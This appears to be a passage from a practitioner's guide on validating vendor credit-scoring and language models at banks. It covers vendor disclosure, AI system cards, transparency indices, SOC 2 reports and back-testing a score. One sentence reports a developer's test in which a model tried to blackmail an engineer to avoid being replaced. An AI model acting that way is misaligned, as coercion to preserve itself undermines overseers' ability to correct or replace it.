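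| Cooperation with validators | Whether the developers' answers agree with their documents | Treat each unanswered question as a limit on use |
| Exit help | Whether the bank could keep lending, and explain past decisions, after the vendor leaves | Keep a working substitute, or do not buy |

A bank can test a vendor's model without running the software itself. Moorthy's validators designed sensitivity tests and back-tests, which compare past predictions with known results, and had the vendor run them. This protects the vendor's code while letting the bank choose the tests. The bank should send the test cases without their outcomes, so that the vendor cannot adjust the model to fit those outcomes.

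An $8 billion lender may not get all five terms. In their 2023 guidance on third parties, the federal agencies recognised that some banks have limited bargaining power and may do better by negotiating as a group. If a small bank can get only one term, notice of changes is probably the best choice. A validator can partly make up for sparse documentation by testing the model, but the tests lose their value if the vendor replaces the model without telling the bank.

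### What to ask for each year

Instead of sending the full questionnaire every year, the bank can ask the vendor what has changed in the version, development data, test results and known limits, and whether the vendor has found, or other clients have reported, any new errors. The validator can use the answers to decide which of last year's conclusions, if any, need fresh work.

A vendor's report of "no change" can be bad news. The equipment lender's model was stable, but its data was getting older while the economy changed. If the vendor stops answering, the bank should treat the model as if it had changed, repeat the main tests and hold off on any new use. Moorthy argues that a bank that cannot fully validate a model should hold its monitoring plan to an even higher standard.

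### The stress-test dispute of 2014

Large banks have already asked vendors for all this, with the Federal Reserve's backing. The Fed's annual stress tests require large banks to estimate their losses in a hypothetical recession, and banks used vendor models for some of the estimates. Central Banking's *Fed orders banks to break open black boxes* describes how the Fed pressed banks to validate these models properly before the 2015 tests, which were to start in October 2014. Banks complained that vendors were not giving them the information they needed, and some feared having to run the tests with unvalidated models. Becker's *Black box blues* reports that vendors were refusing to open their models "to a greater or lesser extent", in a dispute that had until then been private.

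The Fed was pressing banks to meet an expectation it had published in 2011, but it could now object to a large bank's capital plan because of weak risk management, and so restrict the bank's dividends. It had no comparable power over the vendors, so the banks were answerable for documents that belonged to the vendors.

The dispute seems to have faded without a public settlement. The Fed kept pressing the banks. *Model risk falls under the CCAR microscope* reports that examiners used the qualitative part of the stress tests to check compliance with the 2011 guidance at 13 large and complex firms, which dates the report to about 2017. *CCAR leaves modelling teams short of time and staff* describes complaints that banks sometimes had to develop and validate models within a few months. In 2019 the Fed stopped objecting to most banks' capital plans on qualitative grounds.

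Banks complained about vendors again during the Fed's first climate scenario analysis. The Fed began the exercise in January 2023 and published the findings in May 2024. *US banks seek to open vendors' black box on green data* reports that participating banks told the Fed it was hard to assess performance independently because historical data was lacking and vendor models were proprietary. A decade of supervisory pressure had evidently not made disclosure routine. In April 2026 the agencies dropped the sentence telling banks to require developmental evidence.

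### Why vendors refuse

A vendor's formula may be its main asset. A bank that learned the full table of points behind a credit score could compute the score itself and stop paying, and an employee who left the bank for a competitor could take that knowledge along. This is a good reason to withhold code and exact weights, but a weaker reason to withhold a description. FICO, the best-known US credit score company, has stayed in business while telling the public that payment history counts for about 35% of its score and amounts owed for about 30%.

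Vendors also worry that people will use what they learn to manipulate the model. Some companies used to charge consumers to be added as authorised users on a stranger's credit card, because the stranger's good record could raise their credit scores. The worry is more serious for a fraud model, since a criminal who knows that the model flags transfers above $5,000 will send $4,900. But banks already trust their validators with customers' account records, and the vendor can withhold exact thresholds while disclosing its data and test results.

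The time it takes to answer clients is a stronger objection, but a vendor can reduce it by writing a standard set of documents, updating them each year, and reserving extra help for clients that use the model in an unusual way. Without those documents, if 500 clients each sent 200 questions and wanted a call with the developers, the vendor would have to answer 100,000 questions, most of them near-duplicates, and the developers would have less time to improve the model.

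Banks have the stronger case when they ask for documents on a model's purpose, data, results and limits, because they bear the losses and can keep the documents confidential. Vendors can more reasonably withhold source code, at least for simple scores that a bank can test from outside. A bank that can neither see the code nor test the model from outside is relying on the vendor's word, and should limit its use of the model accordingly.

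### What frontier model developers disclose

A car lender that wants a language model to answer loan officers' questions about lending policy has even less bargaining power, because it is one of very many customers. It will mostly have to rely on published documents. The main one is the system card, a report that a developer releases with a model to describe its training and testing.

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 is a useful example because Stanford's transparency researchers also assessed that model. Anthropic has since released newer models, so a bank should read the card for the exact version it would use. The comparison below also covers Anthropic's 2025 usage policy and developer documentation. The last column lists what the EU's AI Act requires developers to give businesses that build their own systems on a general-purpose model.

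| Evidence | Claude 4 system card and usage documents | EU documentation for businesses building on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General strengths such as reasoning and coding; lists of forbidden and high-risk uses | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, acceptable uses |
| Design | Main stages of training, but no architecture or size | Architecture and number of parameters |
| Data sources and period | Broad categories, with public web data up to March 2025 | Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it |
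| Test results | Many results on safety, bias and dangerous capabilities, none on a bank's own task | No specific requirement |
| Known limits | Faults that Anthropic found in its tests | Enough information for a good understanding of limitations |
| Notice of changes | Dated versions, and notice before Anthropic retires one | Up-to-date documents, but no advance notice |
| Test access | Any paying customer can send test cases | No requirement |
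| Performance reports, cooperation with validators, exit help | No commitment specific to a bank's use | No requirement |

The card is long, and candid in places. For example, Anthropic reported that in a fictional test scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A validator learns from this that the developer looks for serious faults and publishes some of them. But the car lender needs to know how often the model will misstate the bank's rule on loans for ten-year-old vehicles, and it can't get that from a general report. As developmental evidence, the card is more useful for judging the developer's testing than for judging the bank's use of the model.

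The usage policy can be more immediately helpful. In the September 2025 version, Anthropic classed loan approvals and other consumer-facing financial decisions as high-risk, and required customers to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose the use of AI. Under that version, a bank that let the model approve loans without an officer's review would risk breaking its supplier's terms. A validator should check the bank's use of the model against the policy before designing any tests.

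The EU duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. They give detailed test results for the most powerful models to the EU's AI Office, not to customers. A lender that builds and uses its assistant only in the United States has no right to the EU documents, but it can ask for what the developer already gives its European customers.

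A bank can test a language model more easily than a bought credit score because it writes the input itself. It can send the same question in fifty wordings or change one fact at a time. A vendor's refusal to share documents therefore matters less for a language model, but without them the bank still cannot tell whether its test questions resemble something in the training data. If they do, good results may not carry over to new questions.

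### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the most systematic comparison of developers' disclosures. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each specified piece of information the company discloses about how it built a model, the model itself, and the model's distribution and use. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

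The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall reflects changes in the test, since the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that those two shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them. The researchers conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

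In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about how they build their models, such as the data and computing power they use. Business customers may be asking for this information and getting it, but four companies are too few to be sure of the reason.

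A validator should look at the individual indicators before the total. The index gives credit for disclosures about environmental impact, for example, which have no bearing on whether a model will quote the lending policy correctly. A high score also isn't evidence of quality, because a company can be fully open about a poor model. The reports on each company are more useful to a bank because they show what a developer has already published, so the bank can send it a shorter list of questions.

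### What supervisors can obtain from vendors

Some authorities can demand information that a vendor would refuse to give a customer. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US banking agencies examine firms that perform certain services for banks. Covington's *OCC RFI on community bank engagement with core and essential service providers* (2025) confirms that the agencies already examine significant providers. Under their established practice, a bank that was a client at the time of the examination can obtain the main part of the report, but a bank still choosing a vendor cannot. The examiners look mostly at management, audit, software development and service delivery, so even a client learns little about whether a credit score ranks borrowers correctly.

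Banks may gain wider access to the examination reports. In November 2025 the OCC asked for comments on community banks' difficulties with their main technology providers. According to Covington, the agency raised the possibility of sharing parts of the reports with more banks and creating a searchable public database of banks' experiences with providers. Banks and financial technology firms responded by asking for more oversight of companies such as Fiserv, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026). In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), bank trade groups listed the 1962 Act as a tool for holding vendors accountable, but only among their longer-term considerations.

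US agencies have not announced an examination of a frontier AI developer under the Act. In May, Roland (2026) reported that they were considering how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos model (*US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic’s Mythos AI, Bowman says*).

The EU has gone further with technology suppliers in general. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three financial authorities can designate a supplier as critical and supervise it directly. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the lead overseer can request information, investigate and inspect suppliers, and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on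 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but they announced no designation and gave no timetable.

In the UK, the Treasury chooses the critical third parties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) records that the Treasury named four companies, from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, which have been under supervision since 13 July 2026. In *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), Linklaters expects more companies to be named over time.

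Neither regime covers a specialist frontier developer yet. Both cover Google's cloud business, which sells access to Gemini models developed elsewhere in the group. Both also cover Amazon and Microsoft, through which many banks use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The supervisors are concerned with operational resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers after a failure, not whether a model's answers are correct.

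## What SOC 2 reports, certificates and vendor validation reports prove

Suppose the car lender asks its credit score vendor for test results broken down by type of borrower, and the vendor instead sends a 110-page SOC 2 report from an accountant, a one-page certificate under an international standard on managing AI, and the summary of a validation it commissioned from a consultancy. Neither the accountant nor the firm that issued the certificate tested whether the score ranks borrowers correctly. The consultancy may have, but the lender has to find out how and on whose borrowers.

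### Inside a SOC 2 report

A control is a routine that prevents or catches mistakes, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the scoring code. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria by which accountants judge a service firm's controls in a SOC 2 report. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sorts them into five categories:

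- **Security:** the vendor keeps out unauthorised users and protects its systems from damage.
- **Availability:** customers can reach the service when they need it, although the AICPA sets no minimum level of service.
- **Processing integrity:** processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
- **Confidentiality:** the vendor protects information that it has to keep secret, such as the lender's credit policy.
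- **Privacy:** the vendor collects, uses and disposes of personal information in line with its stated objectives.

Every SOC 2 report must cover security, and the vendor adds other categories to match its promises to customers, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, which Fitzgerald (2026) wrote for the compliance software company Secureframe. The lender should therefore first check which categories the accountant examined.

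The vendor's management writes the system description that sets the boundary of a SOC 2 examination. A vendor with a dozen products might include only its customer website. If the description does not mention the credit score the lender bought, the report does not cover that score.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the vendor designed suitable controls, usually as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and results. For example, if the vendor requires managers to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, the accountant can confirm for a Type 1 report that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 people who left and check when their accounts closed. A SOC 3 report contains an opinion but no list of tests, so the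 lender should ask for the Type 2 report.

In a clean Type 2 opinion, the accountant concludes that the description is fair "in all material respects" and that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the vendor met its service commitments and system requirements. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, partly because accountants test samples. If an accountant checks 25 software changes and finds that all were approved, as many as 11% of all changes could still have been unapproved, at the usual 95% confidence level.

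When a control fails a test, the accountant records an exception. This does not necessarily change the opinion, since other controls may have made up for the failure. For more serious failures, the accountant qualifies the opinion or gives an adverse one. A lender that reads only the opinion will miss exceptions that didn't change it, and some of these may matter. If 2 of the 25 changes lacked approval, the lender would want to know what they were. Changes to the vendor's marketing pages would hardly matter, but changes to the scoring code would raise doubts about whether the lender is still using the version it validated.

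A vendor may leave its subcontractors' controls out of a SOC 2 examination, which accountants call carving them out, and list what it assumes the subcontractors do. The lender then needs separate evidence about any carved-out firm that matters, such as the one that hosts the scoring system. If a fraud service sends its cases to a frontier language model, the model's developer may also be a carved-out subcontractor, and the examination would then not cover the component that writes the alerts.

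The other is the list of controls that the vendor leaves to its customers. For example, the lender may have to close former employees' logins and check that it sends complete applicant details. The accountant's opinion assumes that customers do these things. The lender should give each task to a named person, because even a perfect report on the vendor does not prevent a dismissed loan officer from pulling credit scores with a login that still works.

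### Where processing integrity stops short

A vendor that offers its SOC 2 report as proof of a good model will point to the processing integrity category. Its definition includes the word "accurate", and the AICPA adds that the category addresses whether systems "achieve the aim or purpose for which they exist". A credit score exists to separate people who will repay from people who won't, so processing integrity sounds a lot like validation.

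The criteria are narrower than that phrase. *Processing Integrity Criteria 1.3*, by KirkpatrickPrice, a firm that performs these audits, lists what an auditor expects under the criterion on processing. The vendor should define its processing specifications and activities, detect and correct production errors, keep records of processing, and handle inputs completely, accurately and on time. The criterion on output, quoted in KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy*, requires the vendor to deliver output completely, accurately and on time "in accordance with specifications".

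The vendor writes those specifications. Suppose they say that a missed payment in the past year lowers an applicant's score by 40 points. The auditor can examine the controls that make sure the software deducts 40 points, uses the right person's record and sends the result to the right bank. The auditor doesn't examine whether 40 is a sensible number for people buying used cars. If 15 would fit the lender's customers better, every applicant with a missed payment gets a score that is too low, but the auditor can still correctly conclude that the vendor's processing is accurate.

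The criteria also refer repeatedly to meeting "the entity's objectives", which in a SOC 2 examination are the vendor's commitments to customers and its requirements for the system. The AICPA counts contracts, service agreements and public statements as sources of commitments. The lender could therefore ask the vendor to promise, in the contract, to test every year whether default rates fall from each score band to the next. The examination would then cover a promise about the model's output, but the auditor would be checking that the vendor has controls to keep it, and would probably not judge whether the statistical work was any good. A vendor is also unlikely to promise a particular default rate, because that depends on the economy and on which borrowers the lender chooses.

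Processing integrity is still worth asking for. In spring 2022, a coding error at the US credit bureau Equifax produced wrong credit scores for about three weeks. Equifax said the scores of fewer than 300,000 people moved by 25 points or more. The software had departed from its specification, which is the kind of failure these controls should prevent or catch. *What is Processing Integrity and Who Needs it in their SOC 2?*, by another audit firm, Linford & Co, mentions adding the category to a number of clients' reports, so the lender's request would not be unusual.

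### SOC 1 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A SOC 1 report covers controls at a service firm that affect its customers' financial reporting. A company that collects a lender's loan payments and calculates the interest would be expected to have one, because its mistakes would end up in the lender's accounts. The company states its own control objectives, and the auditor decides whether they are reasonable. A score that only guides loan approvals has little direct effect on the accounts, so the lender would learn little from a SOC 1 report on it. If the lender also used the score to estimate loan losses, the report could help show that the vendor calculated and delivered the score as designed, but the lender would still have to compare the estimates with actual losses.

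ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. A certification firm audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with annual checks. The standard is more relevant to a validator than SOC 2 because it requires the organisation to consider how its AI affects people and plan how to test it. But the organisation decides what counts as a pass, and the certificate contains no test results, so a vendor whose score ranks borrowers well could hold the same certificate as one whose score is barely better than chance. The lender should at least ask for the vendor's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor adopted from the standard and explains why it left out the others.

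### What AI developers' reports cover

The leading AI developers have these documents too. The anonymous reference site State of AI lists what their SOC 2 reports covered as of April 2026. OpenAI's report covered its developer interface and the business and education versions of ChatGPT from January to June 2025, under every category except processing integrity. Anthropic's covered its Claude interfaces and web apps over a rolling twelve months, under categories including security and availability. According to State of AI, model safety and alignment are entirely outside the scope of SOC 2. Anthropic also obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025.

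A bank deciding whether to let staff paste customer records into a language model needs the evidence in a SOC 2 report and has few other ways to get it. But the car lender won't find out from the report, or from the system cards that developers publish, whether the model will quote its lending policy correctly. Even if the report covers processing integrity, a model may invent a loan term without any processing fault, because the software still delivered the model's text on time and to the right person.

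The lender should also check which service it is buying. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, needs Amazon's report and should confirm that the report covers the service the bank uses to access the model.

### New criteria for AI

The AICPA last revised its SOC 2 material in 2022, when it updated the points of focus (suggestions to auditors on what to look at) but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). In October 2026 it proposed a full rewrite. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the new points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to examinations that start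 on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier.

The proposal would cut the criteria from 61 to 50. Fitzgerald cites a count in which 17 of them contain AI language. Processing integrity would still have five criteria, with added points of focus on AI used in inputs, processing and outputs. Auditors do not have to assess every point of focus, and the AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI components. A vendor could therefore receive a clean opinion under the new criteria even if no one has measured how often its model is wrong.

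The proposed expansion of change management from one criterion to three is less noticeable but may help validators more. The three criteria would cover how a vendor authorises, tests and approves changes. A bank's own test results hold only for the version it tested, so better evidence about changes makes those results more useful. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also proposed new criteria for management's description of the system.

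Another new product is a joint certification from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), announced in October 2026. Fieldguide (2026), an AIUC customer, describes AIUC as providing certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organizations call the certification the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that it combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC-1 goes further than SOC 2 because it calls for regular outside testing of what an agent does, including whether it makes things up. The lender would still have to ask whether the test questions resembled its own loan officers' questions, because an agent that rarely invents facts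 about airline refunds may do much worse on a bank's rules for ten-year-old vehicles.

Accountants can already examine a model's output directly through an agreed-upon procedures report, for which they carry out steps the parties chose in advance and report the results without giving an opinion. For example, the lender, the vendor and an accountant could agree that the vendor will score 2,000 of the lender's past applicants without seeing how their loans turned out, and that the accountant will then report the default rate in each score band. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, from an accounting firm that sells such reports, acknowledges that SOC reports were not built to validate the accuracy of AI. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* warns that developers rarely give access for checks on reliability or bias, but this test needs very little access because the vendor only has to return scores.

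### Validation reports that vendors commission

Of the car lender's three documents, only the consultancy's summary might contain tests of the score. The OCC's *Third-Party Relationships* (2020), a set of questions and answers for banks, describes what a validation report should contain. The report should identify the parts of the model that the validator reviewed, point out weaknesses under a range of economic conditions, and state whether the bank needs adjustments or extra controls. It should also clearly summarize the model's purpose, main limitations and key assumptions. The OCC warned that validation reports "should not be taken at face value" and told banks to understand any limits on the validator's review of the model's processes and code.

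Suppose the consultancy reports that it tested the score on 400,000 credit card customers in 2023 and found that it "performs well". The lender should ask five things:

- Which version did the consultancy test? If the vendor has replaced it, the results describe a model that the lender won't be using.
- Who were the borrowers? Card customers may repay differently from the lender's used-car buyers.
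- What was the economy like? Few people lost their jobs in 2023, so good results from that year don't show how the score would perform in a recession.
- What could the consultancy inspect? It may have read the code or seen only outputs.
- What did it find wrong? If the summary lists no weaknesses at all, the lender should ask for the full report.

Vendors choose and pay these validators, who may hope for repeat business. In a study of pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by factories often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. That figure does not apply to model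 validation, which has its own professional standards, and the researchers changed several things at once. But the experiment gives the lender a good reason to ask who chose the consultancy and whether anyone repeated its tests.

A vendor's report can still be valuable. The equipment lender's validators, for example, learned from one how old the model's data was.

### What a validator can learn from each document

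The table assumes that the SOC reports are Type 2, have clean opinions and cover the product the bank uses.

| The validator's question | SOC 1 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vendor-commissioned validation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor protect the bank's data? | Only as far as it affects the bank's accounts | Yes, for the period and categories examined | Shows a process for managing AI data, not how well it works | No |
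| Does the vendor log and approve changes? | Only as far as it affects the bank's accounts | Yes, usually from a sample | Shows that the vendor has a process | Rarely |
| Is the output right for the bank's cases? | No | No; processing integrity covers only the vendor's specification | No | Only if the test cases resemble the bank's |
| Does the model discriminate? | No | No | Shows a process for assessing effects on people, but no results | Only if the validator tested for it on similar people |
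| Will the model stay the same? | No | No; covers approval of changes, not whether changes occur | No | No; results apply to the version tested |

Nothing in the SOC 2 column helps with discrimination, partly because, according to the AICPA, accountants generally do not use these criteria to report on compliance with laws. The answer to the last question is "no" even for a vendor with excellent change controls, because an approved and logged update can still make a model worse.

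### When the report itself is unreliable

The table's "yes" entries hold only if the accountant did the work. In March 2026, the anonymous author deepdelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar certificates, produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that investors had valued the company at $300 million, that several clients announced they were moving to rivals, and that Delve disputed the claims. Delve attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

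Templates could explain some of this, because the wording of an auditor's opinion is largely standard, but not identical test results at companies with different staff and systems. Whatever the truth about Delve, accountants have wider concerns about SOC work. Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* links to a report in which they warned that promises of "fast and easy" SOC work might compromise quality and objectivity.

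A bank can't easily pass the consequences on to the auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that trusted a faulty certificate may have to answer for it themselves, in court or to their regulators. A simple check for the car lender is to look up the accounting firm's licence and its latest peer review, in which another firm inspects the quality of its work. Another is to ask the vendor to show, on a video call, how it approved one recent change to the scoring code, and compare that with the report. Generic text in the report is a warning sign, especially if it could describe any software company.

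### What supervisors have allowed banks to rely on

In the same 2020 document, the OCC allowed banks to use SOC reports, ISO certificates and independent audits when choosing and monitoring vendors. But the person reading a report should have the expertise to judge whether it sufficiently addresses the risks. Management might also consider whether the report's scope is wide enough to tell if the vendor's controls will meet the terms of the contract, and whether the work follows widely recognised standards.

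The OCC was most positive about pooled audits, in which banks that use the same vendor pay for an audit together, and wrote that banks can rely on the reports. Because the auditor works for the banks, pooling also removes the concern about a vendor paying for its own audit. In its answer on SOC reports, the OCC discussed only SOC 1. It found the Type 2 version particularly useful for judging whether a vendor oversees its subcontractors, but told banks to consider whether they needed a further audit.

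The OCC expected banks to do more for models than for controls. It told management to review, in proportion to the risk, whether each purchased model works as intended and whether the existing validation is sufficient. It also expected the bank to compare the model's outputs with the bank's own outcomes periodically. Models need this extra review because a score can work well for one customer's borrowers and badly for another's, whereas all of a vendor's customers depend on the same controls, such as a locked server room.

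The 2023 interagency guidance on third parties replaced the OCC's document with a shorter text. A bank may still review SOC reports and certificates of compliance with recognised standards, and may consider whether their scope and results are relevant to the activity or call for a closer look. Banks may also still work together or use shared services, but each remains responsible for its own decisions. The agencies did not carry over the OCC's answer on bought models, so its warning about vendors' validation reports lapsed, although the reasons for the warning still hold.

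In July 2020, the FDIC, under its chair Jelena McWilliams, asked for comments on a public-private partnership that would write standards for models and technology providers. Independent organisations would certify those that met the standards, and the scheme would be voluntary for banks and vendors. The FDIC hoped to spare banks, especially community banks, the cost of each examining the same product. It had not set up such a scheme by the time McWilliams left in February 2022, and the 2023 guidance did not create one. Certifying providers would have been easier than certifying models, since existing reports already cover many of the providers' controls. To certify a credit model, someone has to decide which borrowers to test it on, and a certificate that didn't specify them would encourage banks to use the model on any borrower.

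### The case for relying on shared work

The FDIC was responding to a real problem. Many small banks have no full-time model validator, and the person who reads a SOC 2 report may also run the branch network's computers. If 500 banks each spent 60 hours reviewing the same credit score, that would take 30,000 hours, about a year's work for 15 people. Most would ask the same questions and write down the same answers. One well-paid team could do a far deeper review in a tenth of those hours. A vendor that would never show its code to 500 banks might show it to one trusted team under a strict confidentiality agreement.

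Shared testing can also produce better evidence than any small bank could get alone. Suppose the car lender has made 50 loans to recent immigrants in the band where the vendor predicts a 2% default rate. It should expect one default, and would learn almost nothing from counting none or two. If a supervisor required 200 similar lenders to test separately, each would have the same problem. If they combined their records, they would have 10,000 such loans and could expect about 200 defaults, enough to tell whether the vendor's figure is roughly right for this group.

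This argument is convincing for controls. Every customer of the service relies on the same servers, engineers and process for approving changes, so a competent auditor's findings apply to all of them. The car lender would gain little by sending its own staff to inspect the server room. It still has to do its part, such as closing old logins.

The case also holds for shared tests of output when the tests match the bank's use. The lender should compare the loan type, borrower mix, definition of default, period and model version. Even among lenders making the same kind of loan, an average can hide one with a problem. The car lender counted 45 defaults where the vendor's 2% figure implied 20. A pooled study of 200 lenders might confirm the 2% figure for the whole group, and the car lender would still be charging too little. The OCC wrote in 2020 that similar products may carry a different level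 of risk at each bank, so collaboration was useful but not sufficient. Banks that had customised a product might get even less from shared reviews.

The case for relying on an attestation fails if the attestation doesn't test the model's output. If a SOC 2 report contains no default rate, even an expert reader can't find one in it, and the gap remains however many banks accept the report. A shortage of staff is a good reason for a bank to share the testing or limit what it uses the model for, but not to treat evidence about access controls and logs as evidence about borrowers.

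A small bank can still save a lot of time by relying on these documents for what they prove. If the car lender has 100 hours for this vendor, it could spend ten on the SOC 2 report, checking the scope, the exceptions, the carved-out firms and the tasks left to the lender. It could spend another ten on the consultancy's report and the remaining 80 testing the score on its own past applicants.

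## Testing a bought credit score on the bank's own borrowers

The car lender has set aside 80 hours to test the score on its own past applicants. A credit score is about the easiest opaque model to test this way. The same credit file gives the same score every time, provided the vendor hasn't changed the version. The lender's records show whether each borrower later repaid or fell behind. Even a modest lender has thousands of borrowers, so it can usually tell whether poor results are due to the score or to chance. The test requires the scores, their dates and the repayment records, but no confidential information from the vendor.

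### Defining default and freezing the scores

The validator should define default before looking at any results, so that it can't choose the definition that gives the most convenient answer. The vendor's own definition, 90 days behind within two years, is a sensible start. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score Solicitation* (2020) uses a similar definition, at least 90 days behind within 24 months of the company buying the loan. The two are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, and the solicitation invited developers to submit credit scores for testing. The car lender should also count as defaults any loans on which it repossessed the car or wrote off the debt before day 90.

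The validator needs to track every loan in the test for the same length of time. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* criticises analysts who count whether a mortgage has ever defaulted, because a 2013 loan has had up to twelve years to default and a 2023 loan only two. If the tracking period is 24 months, a validator working in December 2026 can use loans made up to December 2024.

The scores must be the ones the lender had when it made each decision. A borrower who scored 684 in March 2023 and stopped paying that August might score 560 today. If the validator used today's scores, the model would appear to have predicted defaults that had already lowered the scores. The loans should also be more recent than the vendor's development data. Otherwise the vendor may have fitted the model to some of the same borrowers, especially if the lender contributes to the pooled data.

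A lender that wants to test a score it has never used needs archive scores, which the vendor calculates from credit files as they stood on past dates. In *The GSE Data Is Public*, FICO offers mortgage lenders up to two million free archive scores, using records stripped of personal details. A car lender would have to negotiate a similar arrangement.

### Whether the score ranks borrowers correctly

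Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans old enough to test, and 400 of them defaulted. The validator sorts all 10,000 loans into four bands by score. Starting with the lowest band, the validator tracks what share of all defaulters and what share of all repayers have been found so far.

| Score band | Accounts | Defaults | Repaid | Running share of defaulters | Running share of repayers | Gap in points |
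|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 37.5% | 8.9% | 28.6 |
| Second | 2,000 | 140 | 1,860 | 72.5% | 28.2% | 44.3 |
| Third | 3,000 | 75 | 2,925 | 91.3% | 58.7% | 32.6 |
| Highest | 4,000 | 35 | 3,965 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, or KS, which measures how well a score separates defaulters from repayers. Here it falls at the top of the second band:

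KS = 290/400 − 2,710/9,600 = 72.5% − 28.2% = 44.3 points

If the lender had refused everyone in the two lowest bands, it would have avoided 72.5% of its defaults and lost 28.2% of its good customers. KS ranges from near 0 for a useless score to 100 for a perfect one. With 400 defaults, chance could move the KS by four or five points either way, so the validator shouldn't treat a fall from 44 to 42 as strong evidence that the score has become less accurate.

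The Gini coefficient covers the whole range of scores, while the KS describes only the point where the gap is widest. The Gini compares every defaulter with every repayer. In this example, the defaulter is in the lower band in 67.0% of pairs and in the higher band in 13.5%, and the rest are ties. The Gini is the difference, 53.5%, usually written as 0.535. A lender that mainly wants to avoid its worst risks may care more about how many defaults fall among the lowest scores. Here, the lowest-scoring tenth of accounts contains 37.5% of the defaults.

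Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac listed all three measures for judging new scores. A validator should also report all three, because a vendor that quotes only one may have chosen the one that makes its score look best.

### Whether the predicted default rates are right

The vendor's documents also give a predicted default rate for each band. Multiplying each rate by the number of accounts in that band gives the number of defaults the lender should have seen.

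| Score band | Vendor's predicted rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 100 | 150 | 15% |
| Second | 5% | 100 | 140 | 7% |
| Third | 2% | 60 | 75 | 2.5% |
| Highest | 0.8% | 32 | 35 | 0.9% |
| All | 2.9% | 292 | 400 | 4% |

The lender saw 108 more defaults than the vendor predicted, an excess of 37%. If defaults were independent, chance could explain a difference of only about 33. Most of the excess is in the two lowest bands, while the difference in the highest band is well within the range of chance. The score therefore fails on calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and actual default rates.

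The score still ranks this lender's borrowers well. Its KS is higher than the 39.7 it would have been if the vendor's default rates had been exactly right. A validator who reported only the KS would have missed the 108 defaults beyond the number those rates predicted. If each default costs $8,000, those 108 cost $864,000.

The lender can keep the ranking and replace the vendor's default rates with its own. The new rates come from one group of loans, so the validator should check them on the next group before relying on them fully. The validator can also ask the vendor whether other clients saw the same rise. If they did, the economy is the likely cause and the rates may fall again. If they didn't, the lender's borrowers are probably different, and the correction should last longer.

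### Breaking the results down

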